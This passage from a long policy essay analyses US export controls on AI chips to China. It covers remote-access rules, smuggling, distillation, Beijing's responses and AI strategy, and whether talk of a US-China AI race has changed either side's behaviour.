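The 2022 rule restricted chips that combined fast processing with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia kept the processing speed, slowed the connections, and sold the result in China as the A800 and H800. In 2023 the bureau replaced the connection test with one for performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just below a second licensing threshold of 2,400. The H20 was weak for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, so it ran finished models well for users.

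In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped sales to most countries. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

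The largest relaxation came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20, whose sale Washington had stopped nine months earlier. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of each product to China to half of what American customers receive. It also requires a third-party laboratory to test every shipment and buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users.

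These reversals may have given China a reason to develop its own chips, largely regardless of how strict the rules were at any one moment. Chinese companies could legally buy H20s in March 2025 but not in April. A buyer who expects to lose a licence within a year has less reason to rely on it, even if its terms are generous.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had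 worldwide at the start of 2024.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one.

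The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because they might be diverted. Chips for American-owned companies there are exempt, provided whoever ships or transfers them reports it. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and worse treatment under the export controls, so the rule depends on the consent of states, some of which have not sided with the United States or China.

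National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s, at one data centre or across several that share work. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about eight weeks. With 750 chips of the same speed, training would have taken about five months. The rule would therefore have slowed a model like V3 without preventing it, though a much larger model would be out of reach. Running models for users is easier than training to divide among unconnected data centres, each below the threshold.

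The bureau leaves other gaps, because it will consider licences case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. Chips that recommend videos during the day can train a language model at night, so an inspector would need to know what they were running.

The legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also backed a bill to give it the power to regulate it, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bureau now calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls", but a court might disagree. The rule is too recent to have affected any Chinese model the public has seen.

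### Are Chinese laboratories short of chips?

Several leaders of Chinese AI companies have said that limited access to computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its being trained with less computing power.

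These people might exaggerate, since a chip shortage gives them an excuse for trailing and an argument for being allowed to import chips. The technical report is the most convincing of the three because it ties a specific weakness to a specific cause. Anthropic also quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". It adds that the Chinese voices calling the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who may hope to persuade Washington to drop them.

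Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, without naming who made it. The estimate matches an analysis of the two companies' product plans that Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, published at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. The figure comes from multiplying each company's expected chip output by each chip's TPP, and it falls to 2% by 2027. It assumes that both companies can carry out their plans, and it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, as well as Google and Amazon, which make their own AI chips. TPP doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, and limits in either can leave a processor idle.

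Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output triples while Huawei's share halves, Huawei still produces 50% more than before. The controls also did not cause the whole gap, since Nvidia and TSMC were far ahead of their Chinese rivals before 2022.

The other common estimate is that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic attributes this to "one study" and says it depends on Washington first tightening the restrictions on China's access to American chips. It is therefore a forecast of what a stricter policy could achieve, not a measure of today's advantage. It also compares what two countries can use, whereas the 4% figure compares what two companies make.

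Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. If only compute mattered, at 4.5-fold growth a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 18 months behind, and one with a twenty-fifth would be about 26 months behind. The actual gap is roughly four to eight months. Chinese laboratories must therefore have far more compute than Huawei supplies, or be making up for the shortage in other ways, and probably both.

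### How has Beijing responded?

China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and published Made in China 2025 the following year. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The second fund was 47% larger than the first. At the same rate of growth, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, so it exceeded the earlier trend by only about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion).

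Two funds are too few to establish a trend, and the 2019 fund may itself have been partly a reaction to US restrictions, because the US had cut off supplies to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019. The funds are also only part of state spending. Even so, the comparison is consistent with export controls having moderately accelerated a programme that was already growing fast.

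China's purchases of chipmaking equipment show a clearer reaction. China spent nearly $50 billion on this equipment in 2024, 35% more than the year before, according to SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association. Some of it will make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, but the threat of controls evidently led factories to buy earlier, before the next round of rules.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is even better evidence, because Beijing acted against the wishes of its own companies. In July 2025, after Washington agreed to release the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That month, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. They then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in September the Financial Times reported that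 they had told the largest firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

The H200 met similar resistance. Chinese customs officers held up deliveries in January 2026, and officials then approved purchases only selectively. In late February Nvidia's finance chief said that the company had yet to earn any revenue from the H200s that Washington had licensed for China, and that it didn't know whether Beijing would let them in. The laboratories' own complaints suggest that Chinese firms still need American chips, so a more likely explanation for the weak orders is that Beijing was willing to hold its AI companies back for a while to secure customers for its chipmakers. It would have had much less reason to do this without the controls, since Chinese firms bought Nvidia chips freely before 2022.

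### Rare earths

China has also retaliated outside AI. It dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which some chips contain. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands announced new limits on chipmaking equipment, Beijing required licences to export both metals. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington released its rules on memory, Beijing banned their export to the United States. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, but its April 2025 controls on them were a response to President Trump's tariffs, not to chip controls.

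The sharpest exchange came that autumn. On 29 September the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls, which threatened factories around the world. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China did the same with its October measures. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, connects the American suspension to the trade talks. Washington has since extended its suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

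These moves came so quickly that China was almost certainly reacting. They also show that each side would step back when the other did, at least where both were losing money. The mineral controls raise the cost of the entente strategy and give Washington a reason to hesitate before tightening its own controls further. But they don't directly help China train models or build chip factories, so they don't show that its AI effort has sped up.

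### Does scarcity make engineers more efficient?

When DeepSeek nearly matched the American frontier in January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be accelerating China's progress by forcing its engineers to get more from fewer chips. There is some direct evidence for this. DeepSeek's engineers compensated for the H800's main handicap, its slow connections to other chips, by writing code that moved data between chips during calculations. They also trained V3 with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory, and designed it to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word fragment.

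The H800 was also legal when Nvidia sold it to China, before the October 2023 rules. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips the controls allowed, and is weaker evidence of the effect of stricter limits.

Amodei replied that the whole field finds such savings all the time. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be roughly on that trend. By this account, DeepSeek kept up with a trend that laboratories with plenty of chips were also following. Scarcity may have influenced which savings DeepSeek's engineers looked for first, but it probably did not produce all of them.

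Efficiency also multiplies a laboratory's compute. Suppose an American laboratory has 10 units of compute and a Chinese one has 1. If scarcity makes the Chinese engineers twice as efficient, they have the equivalent of 2 units, still a fifth of the American total. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could use them too, which would return the ratio to ten to one. Anthropic adds that finding better methods itself takes compute, because it requires many experiments. The argument that scarcity helps China would be stronger if Chinese laboratories kept their best techniques secret, and Anthropic says they are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

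### Smuggling and distillation

Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. If an eight-chip server costs about $350,000, that would be some 57,000 chips, nearly 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The charges are unproven, but they indicate how large a single scheme could be. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Because estimates of leakage vary by a factor of ten or more, nobody can say precisely how tight the controls are.

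Export controls can slow a rival even when some chips are smuggled in, because smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chips to carry security mechanisms against diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), arguing that these mechanisms are untested and may not be feasible.

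Distillation is harder to stop at a border than chip shipments, because the model's answers reach China as text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges. A developer can block suspicious accounts, but a customer who asks thousands of programming questions may be copying the model or just writing software. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such copying is illegal and to make it easier for developers to warn one another. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

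Chip controls probably encourage distillation, since copying a stronger model is an obvious way to save compute. But they can also limit it, because a laboratory still needs chips to train on the answers it collects. Anthropic argues that stricter controls would leave laboratories with fewer chips for this.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls beyond protecting its models from imitators. It buys AI chips in very large numbers, and chips Nvidia can't sell in China are available to other buyers. Nvidia has the opposite interest. These interests don't make either company wrong, but most of the public argument about the controls comes from firms that would gain or lose billions of dollars from them.

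### What would China have without the controls?

Anthropic says that without American restrictions, China would have had all the ingredients to match or surpass American AI. Testing that claim would require estimating how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, how much less they would have spent on Huawei's, and how far the extra compute would have improved their models. It would also require guessing whether Beijing would have discouraged imports anyway.

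Comparing China's AI progress before and after the controls reveals little about their effect. The first rule came out less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the current boom, so Chinese laboratories had hardly any time to compete at today's frontier with unrestricted access to chips.

A rough calculation gives some idea of how much the controls matter. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted markets had recently supplied 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Suppose Nvidia produces 100 units of compute in 2026 and Huawei produces 4. If China gets none of Nvidia's chips, everyone else has 25 times as much new compute as China. If China buys 20 units, it has 24 and everyone else has 80, or about 3.3 times as much. Smuggling and rented chips put the real ratio between the two. Without the controls, cheaper access to Nvidia's chips might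 also have kept Huawei's output below 4 units.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours controls, made a more careful estimate in December 2025, limited to chips produced in 2026. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute from those chips as China. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would reduce the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on which number format developers use. The estimate compares chip supply with and without a particular control, but gives no firm figure for how much better Chinese models would be. It also assumes that China would buy the chips if Washington allowed the sales, whereas Beijing went on to restrain demand.

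The controls have still very likely slowed Chinese AI progress. Chinese developers say they lack chips, they take legal and commercial risks to get them, and they would have had many more without the controls. The length of the delay is much less certain, and any precise figure in months is a guess.

### Slower now, more self-sufficient later

Export controls may spur China's chip industry, though this effect would take longer to appear. Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of compute a year and make 10 itself, with its own production growing by 30% a year. With controls, it imports only 30, but guaranteed customers and state support raise the growth of its own production to 60% a year. China then gets less compute each year for the first five years than it would without controls, and more from the sixth year on. If imports also grow by 30% a year in both cases, its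 annual compute under controls doesn't catch up until about the tenth year.

These growth rates are hypothetical, and the controls on equipment and memory are meant to keep the second one down. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, a Chinese chipmaker may be unable to expand that fast even with strong demand and plenty of money. Anthropic says there is little evidence that China's efforts will challenge the American lead in chips. The forecast for Huawei supports that claim for 2026 and 2027 but doesn't extend to 2032.

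Amodei expects powerful AI within a few years. If he is right, a five-year chip shortage in China could cover the whole period that matters, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s would be acceptable. Someone who expects powerful AI around 2040 should worry that the controls use up American leverage too early. By then China might have a complete chip industry that American export licensing could not restrict, and Washington would have lost its main tool for slowing China down or checking that it was keeping an agreement.

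## Is China racing, and has talk of a race changed its course?

How much a shortage of chips matters depends partly on what China wants AI for. People who say that China is "racing" can mean that it competes in AI as it does in cars and batteries, that it is trying to build powerful AI, or that it wants to use powerful AI to dominate other countries. Nobody seriously disputes that China competes. Some of its companies clearly want powerful AI, but whether the government does is less clear. There is very little direct evidence about whether China wants to use it to dominate other countries.

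### What Beijing has planned and paid for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners wanted a "first-mover advantage" and a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by then. According to People's Daily Online's *AI for Good*, the industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177.5 billion) in 2025. Such figures depend on what officials count as AI, but by its own measure China met the target five years early.

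China's main AI policy today is the AI+ initiative, which Premier Li Qiang announced in March 2024 and the State Council set out in detail in August 2025. It aims to get factories, hospitals, schools and government offices to use AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the State Council's document never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

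China spends much less on AI than the United States does. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year ($84 to $98 billion), with up to 400 billion yuan of it coming from the government. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone invested roughly $400 billion, much of it in data centres. There is a similar gap between individual laboratories. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion by the time it went public, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

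Some Americans have given the opposite impression. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That may have been true of some government budgets, but not once company spending was included. Chinese announcements can mislead too. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years, but the total included loans.

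### Who in China wants powerful AI?

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said for years that his company's goal is AGI, and told an interviewer in 2024 that China could not remain a follower forever. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a step toward superintelligence. Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

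The government has been more guarded. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, told officials to take the development of general AI seriously. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, so neither statement necessarily refers to a machine that matches the best human experts.

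Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing towards AGI. They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and they see no sign of a Manhattan-style project. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* cites a Chinese expert who said at a meeting in Tokyo that some people in China find AGI interesting, but that it does not drive party policy or the decisions of most investors.

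This is good evidence that Chinese policy is not organised around AGI. But the American government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either. American companies are doing the racing, mostly with private money, and Chinese companies could do the same on a smaller budget.

China's choices may also reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, Beijing's preference for adoption over AGI is partly a result of the American export controls, and might change if they were lifted.

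If Beijing's public plans don't mention superintelligence, that is only modest evidence that it isn't a priority. For illustration, someone might think there is a 40% chance that Beijing has made it a priority, and that Beijing would leave it out of its public plans 50% of the time if it had and 95% of the time if it hadn't. Finding no mention should then lower their estimate only to 26%.

### Military AI and the question of dominance

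Chinese strategists use the word "intelligentization" for building AI into weapons, intelligence work and command. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the party congress to develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied published Chinese military contracts and estimated in 2021 that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The two governments count different things, so these figures show only that the budgets were of a similar size.

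Much of this planning seems to be for a war over Taiwan in which the United States might intervene. It is evidence that China wants to be able to beat American forces near its own coast, which is a serious threat to Taiwan, but not that it plans to control the world through AI. In 2018 Xi called for China to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, which is consistent with either aim. The American AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". On published plans alone, it is easier to accuse Washington than Beijing of seeking to dominate.

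The laboratories' links to the army are also disputed. The technology analyst Paul Triolo wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That claim now looks too strong. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle running on DeepSeek's technology, and that about a dozen army tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. But anyone can download an open-weight model, as Chinese military researchers had earlier done with Meta's Llama, so military use doesn't by itself show that the developer is working with the army.

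### Is the race a Western story?

Ó hÉigeartaigh made his case most fully in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. Many people who tell it gain from it through their investments or lighter regulation. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mainly among American companies.

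Some evidence supports his suspicion about motives. Transformer recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, traces the narrative mainly to governments that treat AI as a security matter. It also reports critics' complaint that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests.

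People can profit from a true claim, however, so their motives do not settle the matter. Advocates can point to what Liang and Wu say they want. They can add that Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI in the future, so a lack of interest in 2025 would not prove him wrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh also defines a race narrowly. China's rush to stockpile chipmaking machines before the next American rule was already the kind of reaction that defines an arms race. He has a much stronger case for denying that Beijing is sprinting for superintelligence than he would have for denying any race at all.

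*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, makes the more careful claim that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That may be the best short summary of the evidence. The claim is less well corroborated than the number of articles suggests, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China piece and the research that Transformer's account draws on.

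He had worried about race talk since 2018, when he and the philosopher Stephen Cave distinguished its dangers from those of an actual race. They argued that even if nobody is racing, the talk can spread fear, discourage cooperation and tempt developers to neglect safety. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, repeated their warning and added that constant comparison between China, America and Europe had made the fear of inferiority an essential motive for AI research. The Cairo Review quotes Amodei giving a similar warning in 2017, that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

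Talk of a race could speed one up by making Beijing feel threatened, helping American companies resist regulation, or turning the public against cooperation. The evidence differs for each of these effects.

### Has race talk frightened Beijing?

The order of events gives a rough idea of what Chinese leaders respond to.

| Date | Event outside China | What Beijing did next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 and May 2017 | Google's AlphaGo beat top South Korean and Chinese players of Go | National AI plan, July 2017 |
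| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Politburo statement on general AI, April 2023 |
| October 2024 | Amodei proposed the entente strategy | No known official response |
| November 2024 | A US congressional commission called for a Manhattan-style AGI programme | No comparable programme in public view |
| December 2024 | Washington restricted memory for AI chips | Ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US the next day |
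| July 2025 | Washington published "Winning the Race" | Detailed AI+ plan in August, with no mention of AGI |

Beijing seems to have responded more to demonstrations of AI's abilities and to trade restrictions than to essays and speeches. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that AlphaGo had been a kind of "Sputnik moment". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes a similar reaction among companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

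This pattern is a problem for the part of the entente strategy that calls for scaling quickly, since an impressive new American model may spur China more than any speech about beating it. But the order of events is only weak evidence that one caused another. The table covers only a few events, the Chinese government does not publish its reasons, and it would not announce a secret programme if it had begun one.

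The clearest case of words affecting Chinese policy is Beijing's resistance to Nvidia's H20 chip. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that regulators had moved against the chip after Chinese leaders found Commerce Secretary Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting. Washington had just loosened its export rules, so a new restriction cannot explain the reaction. But Chinese officials already wanted to help domestic chipmakers, and the remark may have given them a welcome excuse.

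In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the industry pace itself while America kept its export controls. The Global Times, a party-run tabloid, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and complained that it aimed to shut China out of global AI governance, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In the passage he quotes, the paper objects to what America would do to China, not to Amodei's description of China's government. People's Daily Online has dismissed talk of a "China AI threat" as a new version of an old story, while also calling for cooperation. But party newspapers print what the leadership wants readers to hear, which may not be what it fears.

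Talk of a race might also weaken the people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told one meeting that the plan's opening line about dominance made things very hard for anyone in China advocating safety guardrails. This is one person's complaint, but outsiders would rarely see this kind of harm even if it were common.

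A few hostile essays about AI probably add little to the distrust of the United States that already exists in China. In the survey behind China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity*, 73% of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a threat, mainly because of Taiwan and trade.

The timing is also a problem for critics of race talk. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, so if China was still not racing to superintelligence in October 2026, nine years of such talk had not made it do so. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires, but so far it has been slow to have that effect in China. The critics could answer that the talk will matter most when Chinese leaders come to believe that superintelligence is close, because those leaders would then have little reason to read a decade of American statements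 about dominance generously.

### Race talk and American regulation

American companies have used China as an argument against regulation for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* concludes that since the mid-2010s the arms-race idea has been invoked mainly by people with industry motives, who have used it to resist regulation.

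It is harder to show that the argument works. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the reason he gave was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. In 2025 lobbyists defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as important to the race with China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Companies would probably have opposed both safety rules and state laws anyway, and given another reason if they could not cite China.

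Race talk may have had more effect inside the Pentagon. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gives the race as the reason to accept less safety. If many officials reason this way, race talk could speed up the American side even if China changes nothing.

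Politicians have honest reasons to stress a foreign threat. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists uniting the public among the benefits, but warns that even good-faith talk of a threat can spiral out of control. But American voters do not seem to have united behind the race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result, though the poll was commissioned by a group that campaigns for artists against AI companies.

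Americans answer differently when asked about U.S. leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly agrees with the White House about the competition, especially people who know AI products well. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important that the United States be the leader in AI. People can want their country to lead and also want stricter rules, so these polls may not conflict. They suggest that politicians who regulate AI have less to fear from voters than the race argument implies.

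### Does hostile language make people less willing to cooperate?

In September 2026 Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, criticised Amodei's language in a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He thought it unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He accepted that export controls might be justified, but said that putting the threat first would make it harder for democratic governments to cooperate with China. He cited a study showing that people resist working with an adversary whom politicians have described in very negative terms.

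Falcucci does not name the study, but his description fits a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans in late 2018. Participants read about a fictional senator who, after a briefing from military and intelligence chiefs, came to support cooperating with Iran against ISIS. Some read that he had previously opposed any cooperation with Iran, and others that he had previously called its government an apocalyptic cult and compared a deal with it to a deal with the devil.

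The demonising language clearly reduced support for cooperation. When the senator was a Republican, average support fell from 2.85 to 2.45 on a four-point scale, and the estimated chance that a participant strongly supported cooperation fell from 20% to 9%. When the senator was a Democrat, that chance fell by only about 4 percentage points.

The experiment supports Falcucci's argument less than it seems to. Both groups read about a senator who had been hostile to Iran, so it measured the effect of demonising a country, not of calling it a threat. Amodei's words are much closer to the plain opposition that the comparison group read about. The experiment also concerned Iran rather than China, and Falcucci himself notes that it tested the public and not the leaders who would negotiate.

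GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which is closer to the subject, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. It asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made an arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. Some respondents first read a short news article. One version urged America to stay ahead of China and quoted a national security official. Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. A third gave a similar warning and included an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking.

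The nationalist article did little to change opinions. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, while the one quoting Hawking had no clear effect, although both included warnings of war. The difference may be due to the speaker, the wording or chance. Most people leaned slightly towards both arming and cooperating, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

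Everyone in the experiment, including those who saw no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. The results therefore show the effect of adding a message to race talk, but not the effect of the race talk itself. Nobody seems to have compared people who read about a race with people who read about the same Chinese programmes without the word "race". Ideally, such a study would also include people in China, preferably officials, but that would be very hard to arrange.

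Such a test might now find little even if race talk matters, because most Americans have heard it many times and one more hostile essay may have little effect on them. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* examined transcripts from CNN and Fox News and found that both increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020, well before the entente strategy.

People in China and the United States share some opinions on AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

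### Is Beijing's offer of openness a move in the race?

China presents itself as the country that does not want a race. In October 2023, a year after the first American chip controls and a year before Amodei's essay, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "exclusive groups" formed to hold back other countries' AI. On 26 July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. He also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China hoped to host there. The contrast with Washington was convenient for China, but the conference had a fixed date, so the American plan probably affected how the Chinese plan was seen more than what it contained.

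Xi returned to the theme at the same conference in July 2026, saying that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo performance by one country. He promised to help poorer countries build up their AI and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large developing countries. In November, at a meeting Xi chaired, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States led the world in superintelligence and would oppose any "globalist regulation" of it.

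China gains a good deal from this position. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that its open models win it goodwill and become more useful as developers around the world build on them. A shared cloud could leave other countries dependent on Chinese technology, much as some American officials want them to depend on American chips. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* connects China's support for international rules with its aim of closing the gap with the United States. Rules that slow the leading country would benefit one that is behind, whether or not they improved safety.

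Xi's offer also resembles the carrot in the entente strategy, except that he does not ask countries to support democracy. That makes his offer easier for many governments to accept. The offer could still be sincere, since Atoms for Peace was also partly a way to win friends in the Cold War. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* seems right to describe China's cooperative language as a mix of real conviction and diplomatic strategy.

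Beijing has also built some of its institutions in response to being left out. The United States and its partners did not invite Chinese institutions into their international network of AI safety institutes, and Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist. In February 2025 Chinese experts set up their own counterpart to those institutes with government support. The exclusion and the blacklisting were policies, and China might have reacted to them the same way even if no American had ever talked of a "race".

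China has given up little so far by publishing AI models openly. A company that trails by several months reveals few secrets when it publishes a model, and it gains users who might otherwise have paid an American firm. Beijing would give better evidence of its intentions by giving up more, for example by letting outsiders inspect China's largest training runs, or by continuing to publish the country's best models after they had overtaken American ones.

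## Would a coalition of democracies hold together and use a lead well?

China can give away open models without asking another country's permission. The entente strategy depends on other governments from the start, because the United States cannot make advanced AI chips alone. It would struggle most to replace these four allies:

| Ally | What it supplies | How it came under the controls | Where it resisted |
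|---|---|---|---|
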